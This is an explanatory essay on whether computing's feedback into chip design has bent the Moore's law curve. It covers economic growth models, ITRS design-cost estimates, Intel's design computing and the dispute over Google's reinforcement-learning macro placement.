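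### Adding people to the loop

Neither argument includes the growing number of people who work on chips. Economists have a simple model of research that can include both people and computers. Let *A* stand for chip quality, here the number of transistors on a chip, and *g* for its growth rate. Leaving out a constant, the model is

g = R/A^β,

where *R* is the research input and β measures diminishing returns. If β were zero, a fixed research effort would give the same percentage improvement every year for ever. With a β of 0.275, each doubling of *A* means that the industry needs 21% more research input just to maintain its pace.

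The research input combines people, *L*, with computing, *C*:

R = L^(1−α) × C^α.

The exponent α is the compute share, the weight of computing in the research effort. Doubling both people and computing doubles *R*, but if α is 0.1, doubling computing alone raises *R* by only about 7%. If companies choose the cheapest mix of people and computing, α is also the fraction of their research budget spent on computing.

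Suppose the number of people grows at a rate *n* and the industry spends the same amount on computing each year. Better chips give more computing for the same money, so *C* grows at the same rate as *A*. Research input then grows at (1−α)n + αg. For *g* to stay constant, research input has to keep up with the growing difficulty A^β, which rises at βg:

βg = (1−α)n + αg,

which gives

g = (1−α)n/(β−α).

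Everything on the right side of the formula is constant, so growth is exponential even while the loop runs. The loop appears in the formula as the α subtracted from β. Cheaper computing offsets part of the diminishing returns, which makes *g* larger, but it can't offset all of them while α is below β. The growing workforce offsets the rest. Growth also tends to return to this steady rate, because when it runs above the rate, difficulty rises faster than research input and slows the industry down, and when it falls below, the reverse happens.

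If the workforce stopped growing, *n* would be zero and so would the steady rate. Chips would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. Naam's gains shrink in a similar way because he assumed fixed resources.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of equation for AI research and classifies its behaviour by adding up the strengths of the feedback loops. A loop's strength is the percentage by which yearly improvements grow when the technology is 1% better, with outside inputs such as human labour held fixed. If the total is less than 1, growth fades without more people. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 it accelerates by itself. In the chip model, existing technology helps research directly with a strength of 1−β and cheaper computing adds α, so the total exceeds 1 when α exceeds β.

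### What fifty years of Moore's law imply

The model needs figures for *g* and *n*. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Doubling every two years is a growth rate of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. The research effort grew by about 6.8% a year.

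In an earlier version of the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain that they calculated the number of "researchers" by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 semiconductor equipment makers from around the world, then dividing it by the wage of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, rather than a headcount. They also assumed that transistor density grew at a constant 35% instead of estimating its growth year by year, and pointed out that any recent slowdown would only strengthen their conclusion. If research had stayed as productive as it was in 1971, 18 times the effort should have produced 18 times the growth rate.

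Bloom and colleagues define an "idea" as whatever raises density by a fixed percentage, so a later idea has to add far more transistors than an early one. They accept that their article might have been more accurately titled as a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for Moore's law.

Dividing by wages also hides the feedback loop. A dollar spent on computing counts the same in 2014 as in 1971, after allowing for wages, although it buys vastly more. Suppose α was 0.1 throughout. Research input, measured by what it could accomplish, then grew at 0.9 × 6.8% + 0.1 × 35%, or 9.6% a year. Over 43 years that is a rise of about 63-fold, compared with 18-fold. Since all that extra input still produced only a steady 35%, diminishing returns must have been steeper than the spending alone suggests. Solving the formula for β gives

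β = 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.068)/0.35 ≈ 0.275.

If α were zero, β would be 0.194. Bloom and colleagues did not make this calculation, and the α of 0.1 is an assumption for illustration.

On these numbers, if the computers available to chip engineers had never improved but everything else had been the same, the steady growth rate would have been about 22% a year, with transistor counts doubling every 3.1 years. After 43 years, an industry growing at 35% has about 240 times as many transistors per chip as one growing at 22%. Both curves are straight lines on a logarithmic chart, so nobody could tell from the real one that a feedback loop had supplied a good part of its slope.

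Yudkowsky guessed that computers a hundred times better would quicken Intel's pace by only about 6%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.012 in the same model. With an α of 0.1, a hundredfold increase in computing would raise the pace by 58% at first. The right α can't be determined from the growth rate alone, because for any α there is a β that gives exactly 35%.

### When the compute share rises

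So far α has been constant. The table shows what the formula gives if α was 0.1 in the past, β is 0.275, the workforce keeps growing at 6.8% a year, and computing becomes a more important part of research.

| Compute share (α) | Steady growth rate per year | Time for transistor count to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 35% | 24 months |
| 0.15 | 46% | 18 months |
| 0.20 | 73% | 11 months |
| 0.25 | 205% | 4 months |
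| above 0.275 | none | keeps shrinking |

A feedback loop of constant strength can run indefinitely without changing the exponential trend, but a loop that gets stronger pushes growth above it. The Moore's law argument is that the trend will continue because it already includes the loop. This follows only if computing's share of the work stays about the same. Someone who expects AI to take over much of what chip engineers do rejects that assumption, and steady exponential growth in the past doesn't prove them wrong.

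Yudkowsky made a version of this objection in a comment on *The Curve of Capability*, complaining that the post ignored how greater intelligence is better at creating still greater intelligence. Replying to another reader, rwallace said he would be proved wrong by sustained, faster-than-exponential improvement wherever people feed a tool's output back into its own development, as in programming tools, chip design or Lenat's program Eurisko. He saw none in any of these. That is fair evidence that α had not passed β by 2010, but we can't tell from it what happens if α moves.

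Steady growth ends once computing takes over about 19% of the weight that human work used to have, however strong the past loop was. That figure is 6.8 divided by 35, so it doesn't depend on α. If α was 0.3 instead of 0.1, the same record implies a β of 0.436, and computing must reach a larger share of the total before steady growth ends. But people were also doing less of the work to begin with. A strong loop in the past is therefore less reassuring than it first looked. It shows that diminishing returns are steep, but it also leaves less human work for computing to take over before steady growth ends.

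These percentages are not forecasts, because near the threshold the formula divides by a very small number, and small errors in the inputs produce very large errors in the result. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of deciding which research spending counts towards Moore's law, and their industry-wide estimates of how fast that spending grew range from 4.8% to 7.6% a year. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 takes steady growth to 164% with the lowest estimate and 64% with the highest. Counting only Intel gives 13.6%, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that estimate mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

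The 6.8% also includes money spent on computers, so treating it all as workforce growth is a simplification. If spending on computing instead rises in step with spending on people, the formula becomes g = n/(β−α) and β is 0.294. With an α of 0.2, g is then 72%, so this simplification makes little difference.

Duplicated research does not change the table. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that researchers may repeat each other's work or struggle to divide it up, so doubling their number may not double the results. One can allow for this by raising *R* to a power smaller than one. But this also discounts the historical effort, so the β estimated from the record falls by the same proportion and the two changes cancel.

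Only the ratio of diminishing returns to this duplication exponent matters, and modellers disagree about its value. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, sets the two separately, and its listed values imply a ratio of about 0.55, double the 0.275 above. However, *GATE* models the efficiency of AI hardware rather than the number of transistors, and its setting for diminishing returns can be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.

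The table gives the rate at which growth would eventually settle, but growth can approach that rate very slowly. If α rose from 0.1 to 0.2 without any immediate jump in productivity, the growth rate would take about sixteen years to climb from 35% to 50%. Even with an α of 0.3, which is past the threshold, it would take almost four decades to reach the infinite value that the equations predict. If new tools made engineers much more productive on the day they arrived, that jump would add to the gradual change, and the formula for the steady rate can't be used to calculate its size.

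No chip will have infinitely many transistors. Thorstad mentions a well-known model from 1960 in which world population became infinite by 2026. Population growth accelerated for a while, then slowed. If a model predicts infinity, its assumptions must fail before that point, but growth can still accelerate until they do.

### The tasks that only people can do

The formula for *R* overstates how well computers can replace people, because it assumes that enough computing can make up for any shortage of researchers. With α at 0.1, the industry could dismiss half its researchers and keep research input unchanged by using 512 times as much computing, which is about eighteen years of Moore's law. Some of the work may allow this substitution, but a team that can run its simulations overnight instead of in a week still has to decide what the chip should do.

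Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model research as many tasks that all have to be done, only some of which machines can do. They call these tasks "weak links" because the ones done worst hold back the whole. As computing gets cheaper, machines do their tasks much faster, but the people doing the rest limit how fast research can go. Automating another batch of tasks gives research a one-time boost, but growth returns to its old long-run rate once diminishing returns set in.

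In the discussion of his post, rwallace relied on a similar principle, Amdahl's law. If a task makes up 5% of a job, doing it infinitely fast speeds up the whole job by only about 5%. A reader who worked in applied mathematics objected that many breakthroughs in his field had solved the main part of a problem. The reply was that each such problem is a small part of some larger one. That is often true, but it can't always be, because somebody eventually solves the problem they cared about.

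Automation doesn't have to be a one-time event. Aghion and colleagues also consider machines that take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Imagine 100 researchers who have 50 tasks between them, two people to a task. When machines can do 25 of the tasks there are four people for each of the others, and when machines can do half of those there are eight. If the tasks can't substitute for one another at all, research speeds up in proportion to the number of people per remaining task. A steady pace of automation therefore acts like steady growth in the workforce. If the effective workforce grows by *m* a year for this reason, on top of *n* from hiring, the long-run rate is

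g = (m + n)/β.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that machines took over 3% of the remaining tasks each year from 1971 to 2014. By the end, people would be doing a little over a quarter of the tasks they started with. We would estimate β from the record as (0.03 + 0.068)/0.35, or 0.28, and the curve would have stayed exponential throughout. If automation then doubled its pace to 6% a year, growth would rise and level off near 46%. Faster automation would still make the curve steeper, so history doesn't rule out an effect from AI. But growth would not reach a threshold beyond which it keeps accelerating, as long as some of the tasks still need people.

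This fits the history of chip design rather well, since software took over one task after another. The number of tasks that machines can do is a poor measure of the compute share, because cheap tasks carry little weight. In a simulation of the wider economy by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over nearly every task, yet capital, which includes the machines, receives only about a third of income. People earn the rest because their few remaining tasks are essential and expensive. Chip designers could likewise have automated most of their tasks over fifty years without changing α much.

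The outcome depends, however, on how easily machines can replace people. Aghion and colleagues show that when the trade-off is as smooth as in the formula for *R*, growth can run away once machines do enough of the work, even if people still do some of it. If machines can replace people more easily than that, accumulating more machines is enough, without further automation. The economists think the weak-link case is the natural one to study, because with easy replacement, research would not need people at all. The weak-link case also seems to describe past chip design better. It stops applying if machines can do every task, because no human weak link would remain.

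β might not change even then. The economists compare research to fishing in a pond that is running out of fish: a better fisherman doesn't put more fish in the water. An AI might cope better than people with the growing amount of knowledge a researcher has to master, which would remove one source of diminishing returns. If good ideas are simply becoming scarce, they will be scarce for machines too.

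### What the model leaves out

The model treats hiring as external to the loop, but chip companies pay researchers from chip sales, which rise when chips improve. Some of the 6.8% a year is therefore a result of the progress it helps to cause. Cunningham and colleagues include such financial loops in their richer models, and they warn that the strength of any loop can change as technology improves or other inputs run short.

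It also has no delays, whereas in practice better chips help engineers only after a factory has made them and someone has put them into computers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers loops in which each round takes at least some minimum time. If each round brings the same proportional gain and rounds shorten toward that minimum, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into a new exponential, at a pace set by machines instead of people.

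The model uses a single number for chip quality, which combines design and manufacturing even though computers may help the two to very different degrees. It also has computing per dollar rise exactly as fast as the number of transistors, and it leaves out any gains from design software that makes a chip faster without adding transistors.

The weakest point is the value of α. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) argues that there is no definite answer to how many times faster hardware development has become in forty years, because the complexity of the chips, the size of the teams, the technology and the standards for a finished design all changed. The public record has better evidence of which steps became faster, such as checking a stated rule or simulating a complete system, so an estimate of α has to be built from evidence of this kind.

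## How much did design tools contribute, and did the curve bend?

For many years, chip companies from around the world jointly published the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which set out what they would need over the next fifteen years to keep Moore's law going. According to ITRS's *Design* (2011), the hardware of a typical chip for a portable consumer device cost $25.7 million to design in 2011. Without the improvements in design methods between 1993 and 2009, it would have cost about $7.7 billion, or 300 times as much.

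If this whole saving came from software running on ever cheaper computers, the feedback loop would look very strong. Most of it didn't.

### The roadmap's cost model

The model multiplies the work by its price:

design cost = (gates on the chip ÷ gates one engineer completes in a year) × yearly cost of an engineer.

The yearly cost of an engineer covers pay and overheads, which start at $181,568 in 1990, and design software, which starts at $99,301. The 2011 chip had 48.9 million logic gates, and one engineer could complete 1.2 million a year, so the design took about 41 engineer-years. The published total implies a cost of roughly $630,000 per engineer-year. In 1990 an engineer completed 4,000 gates a year. At that rate the chip would need more than 12,000 engineer-years, costing $7.7 billion at the same $630,000 each. The 300-fold saving is therefore just the rise in gates completed per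 engineer each year, from 4,000 to 1.2 million.

The ITRS asked the research firm Gartner Dataquest to estimate that rise and divide the credit for it. The 2011 chapter's text mentions seven innovations up to 2009, but its table lists nine.

| Year | Improvement | Gates per engineer per year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 | |
| 1993 | Automated placement and routing by the design team itself | 5,550 | 1.4× |
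| 1995 | "Tall-thin" engineers, who can take a block from RTL to layout | 9,090 | 1.6× |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 | 4.4× |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 | 1.4× |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from synthesis to layout | 91,000 | 1.6× |
| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 125,000 | 1.4× |
| 2005 | Modelling hardware and software together, above RTL | 200,000 | 1.6× |
| 2007 | Reuse of blocks with over a million gates | 600,000 | 3× |
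| 2009 | Many identical processor cores on one chip | 1,200,000 | 2× |

The biggest gains came from reusing designs. Reusing blocks multiplied productivity by about 18, and filling chips with identical cores doubled it. Engineers with broader skills contributed another factor of 1.6. The other four improvements, which are mainly software, account for a factor of about five. Without those four, the chip would have cost about $127 million to design, far more than the $25.7 million with all the improvements but only a sixtieth of the $7.7 billion with none.

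This division is rough because reuse depends partly on software. A company can move a block of RTL to a new manufacturing process only because a synthesis program will turn it into new gates. The model also starts in 1990, so it leaves out whatever circuit simulators, timing analysis and early synthesis had already contributed.

The larger problem is that nobody would have paid the $7.7 billion. Suppose a company expects to earn $100 million from a chip, before the cost of designing it. With the tools of 2011, it spends $25.7 million on design and keeps about $74 million. Without them, it drops the project or builds something simpler, so it loses at most about $74 million. ITRS partly acknowledges this when it warns that without better tools, companies would have to put less of value on their chips. Memory is the obvious filler, since it is one small circuit repeated many times. An ITRS chapter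 on types of product charted how the balance between logic and memory would shift on a chip of constant size if design productivity grew by only 42% per node. ITRS considered that rate insufficient and wanted 100%.

The model also rests on little data. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011), a trade press report from the industry's main design conference, describes growing dissatisfaction with the ITRS cost slide. Several attendees said the slide rested on one company's figures for one design. The ITRS estimate also varies between editions, and the 2009 edition had put the hardware design cost at $15.7 million. Sangiovanni Vincentelli and Sciuto's figure of $50 million to $90 million, for a chip at the nodes of about that time, is much higher than either ITRS estimate.

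A Japanese working group estimated that engineers in 1999 were completing 360,000 gates a year of new logic and 720,000 of reused logic, roughly six and twelve times Gartner Dataquest's figure for that year. ITRS concluded that the saving must be even larger than it had calculated. This follows only if the 1990 figure was right. If the Japanese group counted gates more generously, the 1990 figure should rise as well, and the ratio of 1999 to 1990 would stay the same.

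### The design productivity gap

ITRS had a reason to advertise design tools. The main message of its *Design* (2001) was that the cost of design was the greatest threat to the roadmap, and ITRS (2007) and the 2011 edition repeated it. The warning came from a 1990s fear, known as the design productivity gap, that the number of transistors available on a chip was growing faster than engineers' ability to use them.

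The most frequently quoted figures are that transistors per chip grew by 58% a year and design productivity by 21%. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, traces the alarm about a design gap to SEMATECH, a consortium of chipmakers, which in 1997 gave the rates as about 40% and 20%. The number of engineers needed to fill a chip would rise 14-fold in ten years at the first pair of rates, but less than fivefold at the second. Only the 40% figure agrees with Moore's law as usually stated, a doubling every two years, because growth of 58% a year is a doubling every eighteen months.

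Foster says the industry never felt the effects of the gap. ITRS's own model could explain why. Its typical chip grew from 3 million logic gates in 2001 to 48.9 million in 2011, about sixteenfold, while engineers became thirteen times as productive. The work needed to design the chip therefore rose from 33 engineer-years to 41. Most of the productivity gain came from reusing very large blocks and from using identical cores.

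Some of the burden moved to verification and software. By 2001, microprocessor teams had twice as many engineers checking the design as creating it, and writing the software for the 2011 chip added $14.1 million to its cost. The gap did not stop the industry, but faster tools alone were not enough to avoid it.

Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, who worked on the roadmap's design chapters, later documented a different gap, which ITRS's *System Drivers Summary* (2013) calls the design capability gap. Factories could still print twice as many transistors in a given area at each new node, but since 2007 the density of finished products had grown only 1.6-fold per node. Over three nodes, that meant about a fourfold increase, when manufacturing allowed an eightfold one. The causes included reliability limits, variation between transistors meant to be identical, and checking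 software that used worst-case assumptions. In *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, Kahng's group dates the gap from 2008 and proposes to make up for it through better design.

This is some of the best evidence that design can hold back Moore's law directly. In 1979 Lattin worried that engineers would not be able to fill the chip. By 2013 they could fill it, but could not pack it as tightly as the factory allowed. Better tools could recover some of the lost density, and the curve would rise faster while they did. But part of the loss comes from physics, so that faster rise would end once tools had recovered the rest.

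### What Intel's computers cost

The roadmap's model does not list computers separately, so it can't be used to estimate how much cheaper computing contributed. Intel's IT department has published more useful figures. Krishnapura, Nallapa and colleagues (2009) reported in *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings* that Intel used 80% of its servers, 64,000 machines in all, for chip design. Each chip needed more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for several quarters. Correcting the mask for one complex layer took another 16,000 to 23,000 jobs.

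Sixteen years later, Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues (2025), in *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy*, counted more than 308 million design jobs a week across the company. Intel's computing capacity for tape-out, which includes the mask corrections, grew 631-fold between about 2005 and 2024, doubling about every two years. Intel replaced its tape-out system seven times over that period, roughly once per node, so capacity grew about 2.5-fold on average with each replacement.

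These numbers roughly fit rwallace's rule in *The Curve of Capability* that each generation of chips takes twice as much computing to design as the last. They don't confirm it, because they measure the computing that Intel chose to buy, and engineers will run more simulations when simulations get cheaper, whether or not the chip strictly needs them.

Intel's computing for all design work grew 35-fold between 2010 and 2024, while its spending on that computing rose by only a third, so each dollar bought about 26 times as much. At 2010 prices, the 2024 work would have cost 26 times Intel's actual bill. Intel would have run fewer jobs instead, so treating that larger bill as what it would have spent would repeat the mistake in the roadmap's $7.7 billion figure.

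Yudkowsky asked about giving Intel's engineers ten-year-old computers. According to the Intel figures, the computing that the company's designers could buy for a dollar grew about tenfold between 2010 and 2020, not a hundredfold, so old machines would have been less of a handicap than he supposed. His belief that computing was a negligible expense is harder to defend.

Intel does not publish how much of its research spending goes to design computing, but a rough guess is about 12%. If a server costs $8,000 and lasts five years, the 427,000 servers that Intel pools for design cost about $680 million a year. Servers make up 35.5% of the cost of design computing, with the rest going to storage, buildings, staff and other expenses, so the total would be about $1.9 billion. Intel spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2024. Halving or doubling the assumed server price changes the share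 to 6% or 23%.

This is an estimate of the compute share α, so the 0.1 assumed in the previous section is believable for Intel. The 0.012 implied by Yudkowsky's guess looks too low, since it would leave about $460 a year to buy, power, house and maintain each server. But Intel is only one company, and α for Moore's law as a whole would have to include the firms that make chip manufacturing equipment.

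Computing's share of Intel's research budget also seems to have roughly halved between 2010 and 2024, while computing became 26 times cheaper. The budget grew about 2.5-fold, from $6.6 billion, but spending on design computing grew only 1.33-fold. Under the formula for research input in the previous section, the share would stay constant whatever the price. A falling share is more like the weak-link model of Aghion and colleagues, in which money shifts towards the work that machines can't do. Research budgets are a loose measure, because they include software and the staff of companies that Intel bought. Still, if computing had been replacing engineers easily, Intel would probably have spent a larger share of its budget on it.

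Speed tests suggest why. Intel (2024) ran its own design jobs on successive generations of its server processors. With the same number of cores, the newest generation ran them up to 1.3 times as fast as the previous one. Over two generations, per-core speed rose by only 20% for RTL simulation and 47% for power-noise analysis. Additional cores let Intel run more jobs at once, but a single job rarely benefits from more than 32 threads. An engineer waiting for one long timing analysis gains much less than the 35-fold growth in total computing suggests.

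### Growth by period

The table compares the pace of improvement in different periods. The last two rows describe a price trend and not Moore's law.

| Period | Measure | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1975 | Components on a chip | 1 year |
| 1971–1985 | Transistors on Intel's processors, from the 4004 to the 386 | 2.0 years |
| 1985–1993 | Transistors on Intel's processors, from the 386 to the Pentium | 2.3 years |
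| Before 1995 | Density, at one doubling per node | 3 years |
| 1995–2007 | Density, at one doubling per node | 2 years |
| 2007–2013 | Density of finished products, at 1.6× per node | about 3 years |
| 2013–2021 | Density of Intel's server processors | about 3 years |
| 2010–2016 | Computing per dollar in Intel's design data centres | 2.2 years |
| 2016–2024 | Computing per dollar in Intel's design data centres | 3.9 years |

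Before 1995, transistor counts grew faster than density because manufacturers were also learning to make larger chips. The row for 2007 to 2013 assumes a new node every two years. For the most recent nodes, Intel's table of its server processors lists 22 nanometres in 2013, 14 in 2016 and 10 in 2021. Intel said it more than doubled density at each of the last two steps, so density growth slowed less than the dates alone would suggest. Intel also had its own problems in those years, and its Taiwanese rival TSMC moved faster.

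The curve did bend, but mostly downward, and it didn't steepen when the design tools arrived. The first slowdown came around 1975, just as SPICE and logic simulation were coming into use. Moore attributed it to engineers running out of clever ways to fit more components into the same space. Intel began to automate the design of its processors' logic with the 386, released in 1985 with 275,000 transistors. Transistor counts doubled every 2.0 years before the 386 and every 2.3 years after it. A handful of processors is too few to establish such a small slowdown, but there was certainly no jump in the growth rate.

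The curve bent upward in the mid-1990s, when the industry went from a new node every three years to one every two. In *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* (2001), the economist Dale Jorgenson dates the change to 1995 and attributes it to fiercer competition between chipmakers. The Hot Chips keynote *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)* shows that two-year nodes with doubled density continued, although the 2001 roadmap had projected a return to three-year steps, with 130 nanometres in 2001, 90 in 2004 and 65 in 2007.

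Automated routing by design teams and the reuse of small blocks also date from the 1990s, but neither makes transistors smaller, and the acceleration was in manufacturing. Software for correcting masks is a more plausible explanation. IBM introduced its system in 1993, and factories came to depend on such corrections to print finer patterns. However, the timing is equally consistent with Jorgenson's explanation.

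After 2007, transistor density grew more slowly, while Intel's design computing grew by about 30% a year. (Intel had earlier reported 34% a year over a ten-year period.) That increase in computing was evidently not enough to keep density growing at its old pace, but it may have prevented a worse slowdown, since transistors were approaching the size at which a few stray atoms change how they behave. Bloom and colleagues found that research spending also rose throughout. This spending would have pushed the curve upward even if nobody had improved the tools.

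### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that the feedback loop bends the curve upward, because people use each generation of technology to create the next one faster. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he says that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, a trend that curves upward even on a logarithmic chart. This is also a price trend, and it starts half a century before the first chip.

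In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the Yale economist William Nordhaus assembled a longer series, starting with people who calculated by hand. He found that the cost of a calculation fell perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, halving about every thirty years. From 1940 to 2001, growth in computing power averaged 55% a year, a doubling about every nineteen months.

Nordhaus's data therefore show one large break, around the time electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. A smooth curve drawn through both periods must bend upward even if growth was steady on each side of the break, so the bend is poor evidence for a loop that continually speeds itself up. The data don't quite refute Kurzweil, because an average over sixty years can hide some acceleration, and the two-year interval between process nodes in the 1990s probably produced some.

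If the doubling time had kept shrinking after 2001, it would now be well under a year. Instead, the price of Intel's design computing began to fall more slowly, halving every 2.2 years before 2016 and every 3.9 years afterwards. These prices include buildings and staff, and they are for general-purpose processors. Chips built for AI have improved faster at the work they specialise in. But Kurzweil's claim was about computing in general, and Intel's prices show no sign of the expected acceleration, even though its engineers use computers to design computers.

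People inside the industry had expected much slower progress than a doubling of computing per dollar every year. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) includes a projection, based on the roadmap, in which the cost per transistor falls by about 18% a year from 1999 to 2014, halving every three and a half years. Computing per dollar should have improved more quickly than this, because transistors were also getting faster.

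### No history without the tools

The real curve has no ideal comparison, because no industry exists that lacked design software, or had it but never got faster computers. The leading companies all adopted similar tools at about the same time, because a company without them could not have stayed in the lead.

Memory chips are the closest available comparison. They repeat one small circuit, so their makers had far less need of RTL, logic synthesis or the reuse of large blocks. Yet their capacity grew from about a thousand bits in 1970 to 64 million in the mid-1990s, doubling every nineteen months or so, faster than Intel's processors. Logic design tools can't be what kept transistor counts growing at that rate, though they may still have helped indirectly, through processor sales that paid for new factories. Memory makers also used computers to simulate their circuits and manufacturing processes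 and to prepare their masks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the factory's own computing contributed.

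## Did reinforcement learning outdo older tools at floorplanning?

In 2021 a team at Google reported that an AI system could arrange the large parts of a chip in under six hours, and that its layouts were at least as good as those that took human engineers months. Google has since used the system's layouts in several generations of its own chips. Outside researchers who tested the published method on public designs mostly found that older software did better with far less computing. The dispute has lasted for years, partly because Google's best evidence comes from secret chip designs that outsiders can't test.

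Floorplanning means deciding where the parts of a chip go. Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. A block may contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of small standard cells that carry out the logic. According to The Register (2023), engineers typically spend weeks or months refining an arrangement, both by hand and with design software. The dispute concerns macro placement. Software can treat standard cells as points without losing much accuracy, but macros are too large for that.

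### A game with one score at the end

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) treated macro placement like a board game and used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a program, called an agent, to play it. In RL, an agent tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely.

Ordinary software first groups the block's standard cells into a few thousand clusters, keeping strongly connected cells together, and divides the block into a grid with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average. The agent then places the macros on the grid one at a time, starting with the largest, because a large macro might not fit if placed late. For each macro, a neural network assigns a probability to every grid square. The program rules out positions that would make any square more than 60% full, then picks one of the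 rest at random, weighted by the probabilities.

Once the agent has placed all the macros, a force model places the clusters of standard cells. Connected parts pull on each other as if joined by springs, and overlapping parts push each other away. The program moves each cluster a limited distance in the direction of the total force, then repeats. The finished arrangement gets the score

reward = −(wirelength + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density).

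The program estimates the length of a connection by drawing the smallest rectangle around the connected parts and adding its width and height. For parts in columns 2, 4 and 5 and rows 1, 3 and 7, the rectangle covers four columns and seven rows, so the estimate is 11. Congestion is the demand for wiring space in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the parts are packed.

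The agent receives no score until the end, so it is hard to tell which of its moves deserve credit. In her doctoral dissertation, Goldie gives this as one reason RL was slow to spread from games to practical problems. Two others are that the methods are unstable and need many examples.

The score is only a rough substitute for power, performance and area (PPA), which are what engineers care about. A commercial design tool can measure PPA properly, but may take up to 72 hours per arrangement. RL needs tens of thousands of evaluations, and at that rate even 10,000 in a row would take 82 years. Researchers call the quick substitute the proxy cost. It is the reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

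Simulated annealing can minimize the same proxy cost. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Google's first account of the method, compares annealing with reinforcement learning on identical inputs. Annealing starts afresh on every chip, but Google's agent can first be trained on earlier chips. Much of the later argument is about this stage, called pre-training. For the main results of the 2021 paper, the agent was pre-trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that runs and trains AI models, then trained for up to six hours on each new block.

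### Google's results

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested the agent on five TPU blocks it had not seen. They compared its placements with those Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU and with those produced by RePlAce, an academic program that models the parts of a chip as electric charges that repel each other. A commercial tool then placed the standard cells and measured each result.

For the five blocks combined, the agent's placements used about 3% less wire and about 4% less power than the engineers'. The worst delay was smaller in all five, but total negative slack, which adds up how late all the late signals are, was worse in three. In one block it was 170 nanoseconds, compared with 98 for the engineers' placement. The paper's claim that the layouts were "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics is therefore slightly overstated.

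RePlAce used less wire overall than either, but three of its five placements were unusable because signals arrived too late or wires were too crowded. Google ran RePlAce mostly with default settings and without its option for reducing delays, so the comparison is less informative than it looks.

The claim about speed is also hard to assess. The six hours exclude pre-training, although Google can reuse one pre-trained agent for many blocks. The engineers' placements took several weeks according to the 2020 account, but several months according to the 2021 paper. Engineers spend some of that time waiting for evaluations or asking colleagues to change the RTL, so a faster placement program wouldn't save all of it.

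Google later used the method in production. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, list 10 of its layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. Seven more went into Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* charts the average reduction in wirelength for each of these TPU generations, compared with placements by Google's engineers, and Goldie and colleagues say the margin grew each time. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

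This is real evidence that the layouts are good. The TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project, and Goldie and colleagues say its engineers took a long time to trust the method, even after its layouts measured better than theirs. But the published production figures compare the method with people, so they don't show that it beats the best conventional software.

In May 2020, Google privately compared its method with commercial placers. Its engineers ranked placements of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. Google's method beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. Goldie and colleagues say that licence agreements prohibit a public comparison with commercial tools. If the results are right, they support Google's case better than anything in the 2021 paper, but outsiders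 cannot check them.

### The critics, 2022 to 2024

The first challenge came from another group of Google researchers. Their 2022 manuscript, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, claimed that properly implemented annealing beat the new method. Goldie and colleagues say that a Google committee refused to approve the manuscript for publication because its experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which the RL method did better than the manuscript had reported and beat its annealing.

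Satrajit Chatterjee, who co-wrote the manuscript, lost his job at Google in March 2022 and sued for wrongful dismissal. He alleged that Google had misrepresented the research. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. In 2023 a California court allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether his allegations were true.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, then tried to repeat Google's work in a paper they later revised as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They started from the code that Google had released in 2022. Two parts of it, the force model and the proxy cost calculation, came without readable source code, so they worked out what these did and wrote their own versions. They also rebuilt the annealing program from the *Stronger Baselines* manuscript. Like Google's version, theirs could swap, shift and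 flip macros, but it also had two more kinds of move and better starting arrangements. Annealing and human experts outperformed Google's method.

Kahng had previously written an approving commentary on the Google paper for *Nature*, which also published the paper. He also helped create RePlAce, so he knew the subject but was not a disinterested judge. Some other experts preferred not to speak publicly. Communications of the ACM (2023), a computing magazine, linked their reluctance to Google's power over research resources for academic computer scientists.

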